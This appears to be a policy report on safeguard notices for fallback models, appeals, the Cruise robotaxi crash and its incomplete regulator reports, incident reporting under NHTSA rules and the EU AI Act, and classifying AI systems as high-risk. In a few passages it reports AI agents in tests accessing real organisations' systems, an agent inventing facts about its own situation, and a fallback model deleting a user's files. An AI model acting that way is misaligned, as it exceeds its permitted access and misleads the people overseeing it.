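| The label and its basis: what was flagged, in which category, and by a person or a program | When the label changes what the system does | The user, and the calling program as a code |
| The model answering | At each switch, and beside every answer | The user, the calling program, and anyone who reviews the work later |
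| Which checks and automatic modes are on | At the start of a session, and whenever one changes or fails | The user and the account's administrator |
| Known error rates | In the documentation, with the most useful figure in the notice | Users, and organisations deciding how far to rely on the label |
| Changes to models, rules or classifiers | Before they take effect, or immediately afterwards in an emergency | Administrators and developers, and users whose work is affected |
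| How to appeal | In the notice | The person affected, even if someone else owns the account |

The model's name has to stay attached to the work it produces. A label beside a chat response doesn't help a colleague who later reviews the code, because she sees only the file. An agent that writes code could record the model's name with each change in the project's history, which would also let a team find everything a fallback model wrote.

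The most useful error rate to include in a notice is the share of similar flags that turn out to be wrong, because the user reading it has already been flagged. A low false positive rate can mislead her, since most flags may still be mistakes, as in the earlier auto mode example.

Announcements of changes should include the drawbacks as well as the benefits. Anthropic did this at the end of June when it announced a cybersecurity classifier that blocked a newly reported way around its safeguards in over 99% of cases but also flagged harmless coding requests more often. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) announced a change in the other direction, a rewritten classifier that cut biology fallbacks by about 85% in its tests, and admitted that the model had launched with almost all biology questions blocked. That figure is useful to a doctor wondering whether to try again,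 but it isn't an error rate, because Anthropic doesn't say how many of the remaining fallbacks are mistaken or whether the new classifier misses dangerous requests more often.

### Two notices for the same event

*Codex CLI Cyber Safety* (Vaughan, 2026), a developer's blog post, quotes one of OpenAI's banners: "Your conversations have multiple flags for possible cybersecurity risk. Responses may take longer." A user could reasonably conclude that the same model would answer, only more slowly.

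Suppose a developer asks an agent to repair her company's login page and test the repair. At 14:05 a classifier flags the tests as a possible attack, and a weaker model takes over. A poor notice would be:

> To keep everyone safe, we have applied additional protections to this conversation. Some responses may differ.

This is accurate, but the developer can't do anything with it. She doesn't know that the model has changed, which request caused it, how long it will last or whether she can object. A good notice would be:

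> **Model B replaced Model A at 14:05.** An automated check flagged your request to test the login page as possible hacking. No person has reviewed the flag, and in our last review, 6 in 10 flags of this kind were mistakes. Model B is weaker at coding than Model A and has edited login.py since the switch, so we recommend checking that file. Your approval settings have not changed. Model B will continue until you change the model. You can **pause the task**, **choose another model** or **report a mistake** (reference 4821).

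The good notice is longer, so the interface could show only the first sentence and the buttons, with the rest one click away. The sentence about login.py should stay visible if the agent is about to publish the file.

The application should produce this notice by filling the facts it has into a fixed text, rather than letting the agent write it. A fallback model may have no information about the switch, and as the Replit case showed, an agent asked about its own situation may make something up.

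### Appeals

A person who gets one mistaken fallback mainly needs a quick way to carry on. She can reword the request, accept the weaker model or use a different product. Having people review every such case would take far more effort than most of the mistakes justify, and the answer would usually come too late to help.

Both companies invite users to report mistakes, and these reports help improve the classifiers. But a feedback button is not an appeal, because neither company promises on its page to reply about the particular request or reverse the decision.

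An appeal matters more when a flag affects a whole account. In February OpenAI told users who had lost GPT-5.3-Codex that they could regain it by verifying their identity through a programme called Trusted Access. A user in *Cannot use GPT-5.3-Codex on Codex Cloud* described having to supply government identification and a selfie video. OpenAI acknowledged that the programme might not suit everyone. Verification also doesn't settle whether the original flag was correct, so a developer wrongly flagged for work unrelated to security would have to hand over her documents without ever being told that the classifier had made a mistake.

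Users can't contest a decision without knowing what it was about. In *My Pro 5x Account Received a False “Cyber Abuse” Warning Email*, a customer complains that OpenAI's warning gave too little information to identify the activity behind it, and asks which request triggered it and which policy that request broke. The account is one-sided, and OpenAI may have had good grounds for the warning. But the customer would need that information either way, to correct a mistake or to stop breaking the policy.

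Restrictions may affect people who have no connection to the flagged request. For programs that use its newer cybersecurity models, OpenAI may temporarily withdraw access from a whole organisation if the organisation doesn't give each user a separate identifier. If the organisation supplies identifiers, OpenAI can restrict only the user concerned, after human review and warnings. An organisation that builds a product on such a model should therefore supply them and have its own way of telling customers why the service stopped.

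Users appealing an account-level decision need a reference number, the category and date of the flagged activity, a reviewer with authority to reverse the decision, and a deadline for the reply. The provider should also publish how many appeals succeed. A high success rate would suggest a problem with the classifier, but a low one proves little if most people with good cases don't appeal.

### When notices become noise

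A stream of notices could fade into the background just as permission prompts do, so a provider might reasonably hesitate before adding more.

This was a weak reason for hiding the Fable 5 safeguard, because at 0.03% of traffic, a notice would have appeared on average only once in about 3,300 requests. In Anthropic's early data, even the visible safeguards caused a fallback in fewer than one session in 20, so an average user with 20 sessions a week would see a notice in about one of them. Biologists and security researchers would have seen far more, but their main problem was the number of fallbacks, which hiding the notices wouldn't have reduced.

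Providers can keep the number down by matching the form of a notice to its urgency:

- **A permanent label** suits facts that are always relevant, such as the model's name and the permission mode. It takes no attention until someone looks for it.
- **A single message** suits a change. Ten flagged requests in a row need one notice and a count, not ten notices.
- **An interruption** is justified only if the user has to decide something before the next step. One such case is the first irreversible action after a switch to a weaker model, especially if the user approved the task while the stronger model was running.
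- **The log and the closing summary** can hold everything else, including switches that happened while the user was away.

Pausing before an irreversible action would have been useful to Sebastien Guillemot, whose clean-up task passed through two fallback models before it deleted his home directory. He might have approved the test anyway, but he would have known which model wrote it.

### What can stay secret

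A provider can keep some details of a safeguard private. Exact thresholds, the examples used to train a classifier, and the signals used to judge whether an account is trustworthy would help an attacker far more than an ordinary user. So would details of a newly discovered way around a safeguard, until the provider fixes it.

Telling users that a safeguard acted helps an attacker a little, because each notice confirms that an attempt failed, but it helps much less than a list of the classifier's rules would. Ordinary users need the notice to know that the safeguard acted, and the provider has other ways to slow probing, such as charging for blocked requests, limiting how many requests someone can send, and reviewing accounts with repeated flags.

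If even the category is sensitive, a provider can refuse without giving a reason. This is frustrating, but the user knows she has no answer and can look elsewhere. A deliberately weakened answer presented as normal leaves her worse informed, because she may rely on it without knowing it was weakened.

The hardest exception is an investigation. If a provider suspects that an account belongs to a group planning an attack, telling the group which request raised suspicion could let its members destroy evidence or move to another service. Delaying the notice seems justified in that case, provided that someone outside the investigating team approves the delay, it covers named accounts instead of a whole subject area, and it has an end date. Fable 5's hidden safeguard would not have met these conditions, because it applied to anyone who asked about certain kinds of engineering and Anthropic had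 set no date for telling them.

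## Recording and reporting a misclassified event

A misclassification can hurt people who have never used the system, and a notice on a user's screen doesn't reach them. In October 2023, a Cruise robotaxi misclassified a collision and dragged a pedestrian along a San Francisco street. Cruise left the dragging out of its first written reports to the federal regulator.

### From the wrong category to the wrong manoeuvre

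At 9:29 pm on 2 October, a driver in the next lane hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of an empty Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi braked late, struck her at 18.6 mph and ran over her with a front wheel. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) reconstructs the next few seconds from two reports that Cruise commissioned, one from the law firm Quinn Emanuel and one from the engineering firm Exponent. The robotaxi stopped 1.78 seconds after the impact. About a twentieth of a second later it moved off again and dragged her roughly 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph before coming to rest.

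According to Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), the car's software was designed to respond to a collision by either keeping the car still or pulling it over out of traffic, depending on what the car had hit, where the impact was and how severe it seemed. The software categorised this frontal impact as a lateral one, so it commanded the car to pull over. That may be reasonable after a scrape along the side, but here the pedestrian was under the car.

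A mapping error contributed, because the car didn't recognise it was already in the outermost lane. Remote staff who could have intervened connected within five seconds, but the car was already moving. Koopman argues the car should have waited for them. It had just lost track of a person a few feet away, so the correct label for the situation was "unknown". Cruise had a reason to want cars off the road quickly, since its stranded robotaxis had blocked traffic and drawn heavy criticism.

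The car stopped dragging the pedestrian because of a second wrong label. The Autopian (2024) quotes Quinn Emanuel's finding that the car stopped because a diagnostic indicated a failed wheel speed sensor. The wheel was actually spinning on the pedestrian's leg. Without that false diagnosis, the car might have continued for up to 100 feet. A log entry reading "stopped, sensor fault" would have matched the software's decision, but an investigator could not have learned from it that a person was under the car.

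The accounts also differ on whether the first impact was avoidable. In the January 2024 statement that accompanied the reports, Cruise wrote that its car "unavoidably struck" the pedestrian. According to Koopman's account of Exponent's analysis, the pedestrian entered the car's lane 0.78 seconds before the impact, and the car would not have touched her if it had begun braking at that moment. Few human drivers could react that fast, so "unavoidably" is fair by a human standard but not by what the car could physically do.

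Cruise recalled the collision software on 950 vehicles. It estimated that the fault could cause a collision with a risk of serious injury once every 10 million to 100 million miles. It also reported that with the updated software the car would have stayed still.

### What Cruise knew, and when

People at Cruise also misclassified the crash. Twenty minutes after it happened, the company's incident team rated it "Sev-1", a minor collision, and alerted employees on that basis. The team didn't raise the rating to "Sev-0", a major event with an injury, until 11:31 p.m. The team based the first rating on a description from the remote assistance centre, whose contractors had seen and heard the crash almost as it happened. Koopman found no explanation for the mismatch.

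The wrong rating may have slowed the response that night, but it can't explain the later omissions. At 3:45 a.m. someone posted in the company's crisis channel that the car had pulled forward with the pedestrian underneath. More than 100 employees knew this by the time Cruise met officials that day.

*Consent Order*, the 2024 settlement with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle safety regulator, gives the dates of the written reports. *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office, describes the meeting with NHTSA.

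| Date (2023) | Recipient | What Cruise provided | Was the dragging included? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 October | Journalists | A video that ended at the impact | No |
| 3 October, morning | NHTSA, by video call | A spoken summary and a video | Not in the summary, and that part of the video didn't play |
| 3 October | California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) | A briefing and an attempt to play the video | The DMV says Cruise didn't disclose it |
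| 3 October, before the written report | NHTSA | A copy of the full video | Yes, for anyone who watched it |
| 3 October, afternoon | NHTSA | The one-day report | No |
| 11 October | NHTSA | The ten-day report | No |
| 3 November | NHTSA | An updated report | Yes |

Published accounts differ slightly. Koopman dates the last report 2 November, which is the date on the recall notice. NHTSA gives the dragging distance as about 20 feet, and the U.S. Attorney's Office gives it as over 20 feet. Neither difference affects the main point, that the dragging was missing from NHTSA's written record for a month.

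Cruise planned to play the video at the meetings and let it "speak for itself". Its staff assumed that officials would ask about anything that concerned them. The plan depended on the connection working and on officials noticing something they had no reason to look for. Handing over evidence does not replace a written account. Likewise, an AI company that gives someone ten thousand lines of an agent's log still needs to say in writing which line matters.

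There was no technical excuse for leaving the dragging out of the written report. NHTSA asks on its form for a description of what happened before, during and after the crash, and the dragging was most of what happened after it. A paralegal with little oversight drafted and filed the report, but Koopman also found that the deputy general counsel and the communications director had approved a draft of the narrative that omitted the dragging.

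### Whether Cruise meant to mislead

Quinn Emanuel concluded in January 2024 that the evidence so far did not establish that Cruise's leaders or employees had tried to mislead regulators. It blamed poor leadership, a hostile attitude to regulators and a fixation on correcting news reports that had overlooked the other driver. Ten months later, Cruise accepted responsibility for a criminal charge of providing a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence a federal investigation.

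These conclusions conflict less than they seem to. The law firm's finding rests largely on the meetings, where Cruise tried to show the whole video, while the charge concerned the written report. An intent to influence an investigation is also broader than an intent to hide a fact, and Cruise could hardly have hoped to hide the dragging from an agency that already had the footage. Still, the admission was part of a negotiated settlement and was never tested at trial.

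Smith (2024) pointed out that the law firm's clients included both Cruise and GM, and that its report covered Cruise's internal discussions at length but not GM's. The investigators didn't interview DMV officials, whose version of the meeting conflicts with Cruise's. Koopman advises readers to assume that both commissioned reports present the most favourable picture possible.

Cruise paid $1.5 million under the NHTSA order and a $500,000 criminal fine. Prosecutors deferred the criminal case for three years and can revive it if the company breaks the terms. California's Public Utilities Commission settled separately for $112,500, according to Transport Topics' *Cruise Admits to Falsifying Report Over 2023 Crash*. The California DMV suspended Cruise's permits on 24 October after learning of the dragging from another agency, and the suspension probably cost the company far more than these penalties.

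The one-day report gave NHTSA a materially incomplete account, so it was misreporting as the term is used here, regardless of intent, though intent determined whether it was also a crime.

By the time of the NHTSA settlement, Cruise had also reviewed all its earlier crash reports and added missing details about the automated system to four of them, all for low-speed crashes without severe injuries. An organisation that finds one incomplete report should also review and correct its earlier ones, since the same habits probably affected others.

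### What a car has to record

An investigator first needs to know whether a person or the automation was driving. UN Regulation No. 157, which European and many other countries apply, covers cars that can keep their lane on motorway-type roads without the driver's constant attention. It requires a data storage system for automated driving, which logs:

- when the automation was switched on
- when it went off, and whether the driver used the off switch, the steering wheel or a pedal
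- when the car asked the driver to take over, and why, for example because of a planned exit, an unexpected event or a system failure
- the start and end of emergency manoeuvres
- a detected collision
- the start of a minimum-risk manoeuvre, which brings the car to a stop if the driver doesn't respond
- severe failures of the system or the vehicle

Amendments that raised the permitted speed to 130 km/h also added entries for lane changes. Each entry has a date, a time accurate to within one second, the software version and, where relevant, a reason. The manufacturer has to protect the log against tampering and keep it readable after a serious crash. Once the storage is full, new entries overwrite the oldest.

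This regulation doesn't apply in the United States or cover driverless taxis, but the Cruise crash shows the uses and limits of such a log. An investigator who saw an entry for a collision followed by one for a minimum-risk manoeuvre would have known that the car had moved after hitting something. The log would not have shown that the car classified the collision as lateral, because the regulation doesn't require the car to record its classification. One-second accuracy is also too coarse to separate a stop from a restart a twentieth of a second later. Such a log can establish who was in control, but an investigator also needs the label and the evidence behind it to explain why the system acted.

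### Why a crash counts for thirty seconds

NHTSA has changed its crash-reporting rule since the Cruise crash. Its *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) took effect on 16 June 2025 and runs for three years from its issue that April. A company now has five calendar days, instead of one, to report a serious crash after receiving notice of it. Serious crashes include those that kill someone, send someone to hospital, set off an air bag or involve a pedestrian or cyclist. The order also replaces the fixed ten-day update with one due by the 15th of the month after a company receives materially new information.

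The order covers automated driving systems, which do all the driving at least some of the time, and "Level 2" driver assistance, which steers and controls speed while a person must stay attentive. A crash counts if either system was engaged at any time from 30 seconds before the crash began until it ended. A failed attempt to switch the system on also counts as engagement.

NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), a notice from May, justifies the 30-second window on the grounds that handing control between car and driver takes time and that a driver may be confused about which mode is on. Suppose a driver-assistance system switches itself off two seconds before the car hits a barrier. If only the system's state at impact counted, this would be classified as an ordinary human crash, although the driver had almost no time to react. The window also includes some crashes that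 had nothing to do with the automation, such as one in which the driver took control 25 seconds before impact and then made a mistake. NHTSA accepts this because a report is a reason to examine a crash and doesn't establish its cause.

Records of AI agents also need to cover a period before the damage appears. If a user turns off automatic approval just before the damage appears, or a weaker model hands the task back to a stronger one, a record of the state at the time of the damage will point to the wrong cause. Thirty seconds would rarely be long enough for an agent, whose mistake may come hours before its effect, so the record should go back at least to the start of the task.

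NHTSA decided in May to keep the order unchanged while it plans to make it a permanent regulation. It rejected suggestions to verify the reports independently, because checking would delay them and the agency wants to hear about a crash while the evidence is fresh. Companies therefore have to report even alleged crashes. NHTSA expects companies to update about 9% of serious-crash reports for driver assistance and 4% of those for automated driving.

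Fast reporting produces some bad data. According to NHTSA's crash statistics page, companies had sometimes reported Level 2 systems as automated driving, and the reverse. Anyone who used those categories to compare the two technologies would have attributed some crashes to the wrong one. NHTSA also doesn't collect total mileage under the order, so a company with many reports may simply have more cars on the road.

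### When a test reaches a real organisation

Companies test what AI agents can do to computer systems by running them against purpose-built targets. The safety of such a test depends on a label that separates the systems in the test from everyone else's. On 30 July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that agents under test had reached real organisations. On 10 September, OpenAI told the Australian government about access by its agents on 18 June, 84 days earlier.

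An agent may act on a real system during an exercise because it mistakes the system for part of the exercise, which is a misclassification. Or it may recognise that the system is real and carry on, in which case a better label wouldn't have stopped it. Blocking access to anything outside the test network guards against both, but the second case also raises a question about how the model behaves outside tests. A disclosure should therefore state which one happened and the evidence for that conclusion.

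As with a false report, the best evidence is what the agent had received before it acted: its instructions, the list of permitted targets and anything that indicated who owned the system. The agent's written reasoning isn't conclusive if it calls a target "simulated". An agent told that everything is an exercise has some grounds for believing it, but those grounds weaken once it comes across real customers' names. Investigators should find the first sign in the record that the target was real and check what the agent did next.

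An agent that reads an organisation's real records while believing they are invented causes the organisation the same problem as one that knows they are real. The organisation needs a direct message, because a public post that doesn't name it gives it no reason to check its own systems.

The 84 days run from the access, whereas reporting deadlines usually run from the day a company learns of an event. If a company gives notice on day 84 after finding out on day 80, its monitoring is at fault, but if it found out on day 2, it delayed the notice for nearly twelve weeks. A notice should give the dates of both the event and its discovery, so that the recipient can tell where the delay occurred. The whole delay still matters to the recipient, because if it keeps access logs for 60 days, the logs of the event will be gone by the time the notice arrives.

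Where real people or systems may be affected, NHTSA's approach seems better than waiting until the company is sure what happened, even though false alarms take up the recipient's time. Under that approach, the company reports what is alleged, marks it as unconfirmed, and updates it.

### What the event record should contain

The ordinary audit log supplies part of the record. An event that harms someone needs more, and the Cruise crash shows why.

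| What to record | In the Cruise crash |
|---|---|
| The category assigned, and the evidence for it | Lateral collision, although the car had struck her with its front |
| The action that the category triggered | Pulling over instead of staying still |
| The effect, from a source other than the system's own verdict | Camera footage of her legs beside the car throughout |
| The software version, mode and controls, from before the event until it ended | Driverless, with remote staff connecting after the car had moved off |
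| Each severity rating, with its author, time and basis | "Sev-1" for more than an hour and a half |
| When people learned each important fact | The message at 3:45 a.m. |
| What the organisation told each outside party, with a copy | Different versions for journalists, the city, the state and NHTSA |

The last two rows protect honest staff and expose dishonest ones. Quinn Emanuel had to interview 88 people and review over 200,000 documents, largely to work out who knew what and who had told whom.

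Someone should also copy the relevant data before anyone repairs the system. Koopman found no mention in the reports of any methodical effort to preserve evidence such as the car's configuration and the communication logs, apart from a download from the vehicle.

### The first report

A first report can be short and incomplete, but it has to describe the whole event, including how it ended. On the afternoon of 3 October, Cruise could have written: "After stopping, the vehicle moved forward about 20 feet with the pedestrian underneath. We do not yet know why." Cruise already knew enough to write this without further investigation.

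The report should separate what the organisation knows from what it suspects and what it hasn't established. An empty field is ambiguous, so the Standing General Order requires a company that can't answer a question to state the reason. Here is an invented first report to a company whose records an agent has read during a test:

> An AI agent we were testing read customer records on your server on 3 March between 14:20 and 14:50 UTC. We discovered this at 09:10 on 4 March and stopped the test at 09:25. We know that the agent read at least 40 records and that the server was not part of our test. We suspect that the agent mistook your server for one of ours, and we are checking the agent's record. We do not know whether it changed or copied anything. We have preserved our logs and can send you the parts that concern you. We ask you to keep your access logs from 1 March onwards. We will write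 again by 17:00 on 6 March, even if we have learned nothing new.

The phrase "at least" matters because early counts tend to grow. The suspicion about the agent's motive comes after the facts the recipient can act on. Cruise got this order wrong by putting the other driver's fault first. That part of its account was true, but it drew attention away from the part about its own car.

### Correcting an earlier statement

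When a company finds an error in a report to NHTSA, it must contact the agency as soon as possible and note the correction in an updated report. The updated report must contain all the required information and may not refer the reader back to the old one. Otherwise someone who finds only one version could miss the change.

That rule produces a complete new account, but it can bury the correction inside it. The organisation should also put the old and new statements side by side at the top:

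> **Correction to our report of 4 March.** We wrote that the agent had read at least 40 records and that we did not know whether it had changed any. It read 212 and changed 3. Our first count left out a second session. We learned this at 16:00 on 5 March. The full report below replaces the earlier one.

The correction should go to everyone who received the original. Cruise issued its first press statement before its crisis team knew about the dragging, so the statement may have been an honest mistake. Leaving it in place after the company learned the truth was worse. Similarly, giving NHTSA the video didn't correct the written report, which other people might read without seeing the footage.

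Prompt correction is also cheaper. Under the Standing General Order, each day of a violation counts separately, at up to $27,874 a day, so an omission in one report that lasted from 3 October to 3 November could cost about $864,000.

### Article 73 of the EU AI Act

Article 73 of the EU AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk AI system to report serious incidents to the authorities of the country where they occurred. An incident is serious if the system directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of legal obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. In 2026, lawmakers postponed the Act's main duties for high-risk systems, so the article has had little practical effect so far.

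The provider has to report as soon as it establishes a causal link between the system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one. The latest dates depend on the harm:

- **Two days** for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a widespread infringement
- **Ten days** for a death
- **Fifteen days** for any other serious incident

These periods start when the provider becomes aware of the incident or, where applicable, when the deployer does. A hospital that takes ten days to tell its supplier about an injury may therefore leave the supplier only five days to report it. The Act requires deployers to inform the provider immediately, and a provider would be wise to also name a contact and set a deadline in its contracts.

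If the provider doesn't yet have all the facts, it may file an incomplete report and complete it later. It must then investigate, assess the risk and correct the problem. Until it has informed the authorities, it may not alter the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. This can conflict with the wish to repair a dangerous fault at once, but switching the system off and keeping a copy of the faulty version usually stops the danger and preserves the evidence.

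Article 73 would not have applied to the Cruise crash even in Europe, because road vehicles have separate approval rules. It also would not cover many accidents with AI agents. A coding agent is not normally a high-risk system, and an agent that briefly reads a company's records may not cause any of the listed harms. Article 55 partly fills this gap by requiring providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, broadly the most capable ones, to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office without undue delay. But it uses the same idea of a serious incident, so a provider could still decide that a short intrusion doesn't qualify.

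Under both articles, the report goes to public authorities. Neither requires the provider to tell the person or organisation harmed, so a provider's own procedure needs to specify who will contact them and how soon.

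## Justifying a low-risk classification to a regulator

The reporting duties in Article 73 of the EU AI Act apply only to "high-risk" systems. The provider, the company that develops a system and puts it on the market, usually decides whether the system is high-risk. If it decides that the system isn't, most of the Act's duties don't apply to the provider or to the deployer, the organisation that uses the system under its own authority. The provider therefore has to be able to defend its decision if a regulator asks.

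The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), also called the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed some of the tests in July 2026 and postponed the rules. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), the high-risk duties apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by the safety laws listed in Annex I, such as medical devices, toys and lifts.

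These duties apply to a system that was on the market before the date that applies to it only if its design later changes significantly. Systems meant for public authorities have a separate rule. A private employer's recruitment tool that went on sale in November 2027 and whose design never changed significantly could therefore stay outside these duties indefinitely.

### The product safety route

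Article 6 of the AI Act sets out two ways an AI system can be classified as high-risk. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the amended Act, shows the current wording.

The first route applies only if the AI is a product covered by a law in Annex I, or a safety component of one, and if that law requires a third-party assessment of the product before sale.

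The amendment narrowed this route: AI used solely for convenience, efficiency, user assistance or similar purposes unrelated to safety no longer counts as a safety component, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. For example, software that decides which lift answers a call is not a safety component if a fault only makes people wait longer, but it is one if a fault could move the lift while the doors are open, whatever its maker calls it. The amendment also excludes products that need an outside assessment only for reasons unrelated to health and safety, such as radio interference.

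### The listed uses

The second route covers the uses listed in Annex III, which are grouped into eight areas, including education, employment, essential services and law enforcement. A system is high-risk under this route only if its intended purpose includes one of the specific uses listed within an area. For employment, these include analysing and filtering job applications and evaluating candidates.

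The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explain how to apply these tests. The Commission published the draft on 19 May, after the Act's deadline of 2 February. According to Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High Risk Classification 2026*, the consultation ran until 23 July and the Commission plans to adopt the final version by the end of 2026. As of early October it appears not to have done so, and details may still change. Even the final guidelines won't be binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but Addleshaw Goddard's *EU AI Act draft Commission guidelines classification high risk AI systems* says national regulators are expected to follow them.

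**Intended purpose** means the use the provider describes in its instructions, sales materials and technical documents, so the provider has some control over the classification. But if a provider presents a general-purpose system as suitable for almost anything and doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses, the European Commission treats those uses as intended. A clause in the terms of service isn't enough to exclude them. For example, an office agent whose terms forbid hiring decisions would still be high-risk if the provider's demonstration video showed it picking candidates for interview.

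**Human involvement** doesn't change what a system is for, so the European Commission ignores it when deciding whether a use is on the high-risk list. A provider can't make a candidate-ranking tool low-risk by requiring a recruiter to approve each ranking. This avoids the circularity described in the section on defining categories, where an action is put in a lower tier because it has an approval prompt, and the prompt is then removed because the tier is low. Human involvement can still help show that the system performs only a minor task and so qualifies for an exemption.

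The Commission's draft treats an agentic system as a single system if its linked actions together serve a high-risk purpose. If one agent extracts skills from CVs, a second compares them with the vacancy and a third drafts invitations, the provider can't claim that each is harmless alone. Components can still be exempt if they are genuinely separable and their outputs don't materially influence the decision. Read literally, however, another passage denies the exemption to any component of an agentic system, even an agent that only renames files. The Commission probably doesn't intend this, so the final version should settle the point.

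### The four exemptions

Article 6(3) exempts a system with a listed use if it doesn't pose a significant risk of harm, for instance because it doesn't materially influence decisions. To qualify, the system must meet at least one of four conditions. The examples here come from the Commission's draft or follow it closely.

| Condition | Could qualify | Would not qualify |
|---|---|---|
| (a) It performs a narrow procedural task | Sorting school applications by the grade applied for | Marking documents as "useful" or "less useful" |
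| (b) It improves the result of completed human work | Flagging contradictions in a finished report | Replacing a decision with a substantially different one |
| (c) It detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them | Comparing completed benefit checks with earlier ones for quality control | Proposing outcomes for live cases |
| (d) It prepares for an assessment | Giving an official references to the relevant law | Recommending a decision in a particular case |

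The exemptions apply only to systems that would otherwise be high-risk under Annex III. The Commission says a provider doesn't have to assess the risk separately once its system meets one of the conditions. But the Commission interprets each condition narrowly and excludes systems that materially influence the outcome of a decision. In practice, the provider has to show both that the system's task is minor and that the decision doesn't depend on that task.

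Condition (c) allows the system the largest role, because its findings may lead a person to revise an earlier decision. The person must first examine the case properly, and the system must explain the discrepancy as well as flag it.

### Profiling removes the exemption

A system with a listed use is always high-risk if it profiles people, even if it meets one of the four conditions. The Act takes its definition of profiling from EU data protection law, which defines it as automated processing of personal data to evaluate personal aspects of someone, such as performance at work, health, reliability or behaviour.

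Scoring an applicant on how well she would do the job is clearly profiling, but sorting people by age or height isn't necessarily profiling if nobody uses the result to judge or predict anything about them.

Profiling can make a tool high-risk even if the people profiled aren't the ones the decision is about. The European Commission gives the example of a tool that looks for inconsistencies in a company's hiring decisions. Such a tool could qualify under condition (c), but the one in the example also evaluates the recruiters' personal characteristics, so it is high-risk.

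### What the provider must document and register

The provider has to write down its assessment before it sells the system or puts it into service, and give the document to the authorities on request. Under the Commission's draft, the assessment should cover:

- the system's intended purpose
- why the system would otherwise be high-risk
- which exemption applies, and why
- why the system doesn't profile people

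The provider must also register itself and the exempted system in an EU database. SpringLex's *Article 49 Registration* (2024) reproduces the original duty. The Commission proposed abolishing it for exempted systems, but lawmakers kept it because, they said, regulators and the public need to be able to find these systems. They also reduced the information required.

The Commission encourages deployers to check the database before they buy. An entry shows that a provider has claimed an exemption, but nobody has to approve the claim first, so a careful buyer should also ask for the full assessment.

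Registration also misses some systems. A provider that claims an exemption under Article 6(3) has to register the system, but one that decides its system has no listed use doesn't have to register anything. A company that wants to avoid attention therefore has a reason to describe its product vaguely and not claim the exemption.

### A tool that sorts job applications

Suppose a company sells a tool that converts the CV in each application into a standard format, marks exact duplicates, and compares the CV with the job requirements to place it in a "strong match" or "other" folder.

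The provider claims exemptions (a) and (d). It argues that the tool only sorts documents, which is a procedural task, and that the sorting prepares for the recruiter's assessment. The tool rejects nobody, and the recruiter can open either folder. The provider can also point out that the Act's examples of narrow procedural tasks include classifying documents into categories and detecting duplicates.

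The regulator would probably accept this argument for the first two functions and reject it for the third. The Commission's draft treats converting file formats as preparation, but counts assessing how well a candidate fits the job description as filtering. The recruiter's final say doesn't change this, because the tool only has to influence the choice appreciably. Comparing a person's skills and experience with a job is also very likely profiling, which would rule out both exemptions. Since the three functions form one product, the whole product would be high-risk. The provider would also be arguing against a general presumption, because the European Commission's overview page, *AI Act*, gives CV-sorting software as an example of a high-risk use.

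A few facts would decide a less obvious case:

| Fact | Supports the exemption | Supports "high-risk" |
|---|---|---|
| What the folders are based on | The vacancy number | The applicant's fit with the job |
| What the recruiter sees | Every application, in order of arrival | Strong matches first |
| What happens if a document is missing | The tool asks the applicant for it | The tool moves the application down the list |
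| What the sales material promises | All CVs in one format | The best candidates first |
| Where the output goes | To the recruiter | To another program that ranks candidates |

*Employment Spotlight*, a guide for employers by the law firm McCann FitzGerald, offers a similar rule of thumb. A tool that materially influences someone's career prospects is likely to be high-risk, while a purely logistical one is likely to be outside the category or exempt.

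Records of use can help show how much influence the tool has. If 400 people apply and the tool labels 60 of them "strong match", recruiters might open all 60 of those CVs but only 17 of the other 340. An applicant without the label would then have a 1 in 20 chance of anyone reading her CV, and it would be hard to argue that the tool doesn't affect the outcome. These records aren't conclusive, because the legal test is what the provider intended. But a provider that sells the tool as a way to read fewer CVs would find it hard to argue that it didn't intend this effect.

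The hardest cases involve fixed requirements. For example, a hospital might use the tool to set aside applicants without a nursing licence. The Commission's draft treats a tool that searches for candidates using the recruiter's criteria, such as years of experience, as high-risk with no exemption. The tool's provider could reply that a licence is a legal condition of the job and involves no judgement of merit. It would have a better case if the tool only flagged the missing licence and prompted the applicant to send it, since the draft allows an exemption for returning incomplete forms. If the check is a simple rule with no inference, the software may not be an AI system under the Act.

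The provider's safest course is to remove the matching function, or sell it separately and accept that it is high-risk. Its assessment of what remains could then be short:

> The tool converts CVs into one format, marks exact duplicates and files applications by vacancy number, in order of arrival. Recruiters use it to process job applications, a use listed in Annex III, point 4(a). We claim the exemption in Article 6(3)(a) because the tool performs a narrow procedural task. It does not compare applicants with the job or with each other, and recruiters see every application. It does no profiling, because it copies qualifications and dates but does not use them to evaluate or predict anything about the applicant. When we swapped the qualifications in 200 pairs of CVs, no application changed its folder or its place in the order. We attach screenshots and current sales material.

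The Commission's draft doesn't require the last paragraph, but without it the regulator has only the provider's word. The provider should repeat the test whenever it updates the tool. A customer can also change the classification by modifying the tool. For example, an employer that modifies it to rank applicants may take on the provider's duties.

### If the regulator disagrees

Article 80 lets a market surveillance authority, the national regulator that checks products on the market, evaluate an exempted system if it has sufficient reason to think the system is high-risk. The authority can look for exempted systems in the EU database and ask for the provider's assessment.

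If the authority finds that the system is high-risk, it orders the provider to bring it into compliance by a set date. The provider of the application sorter would have to either add risk management, technical documentation, logging, human oversight and the other safeguards for high-risk systems, or remove the matching function. The provider must correct every affected copy on the EU market. A provider that misses the deadline faces a fine, and the authority can restrict the system or take it off the market.

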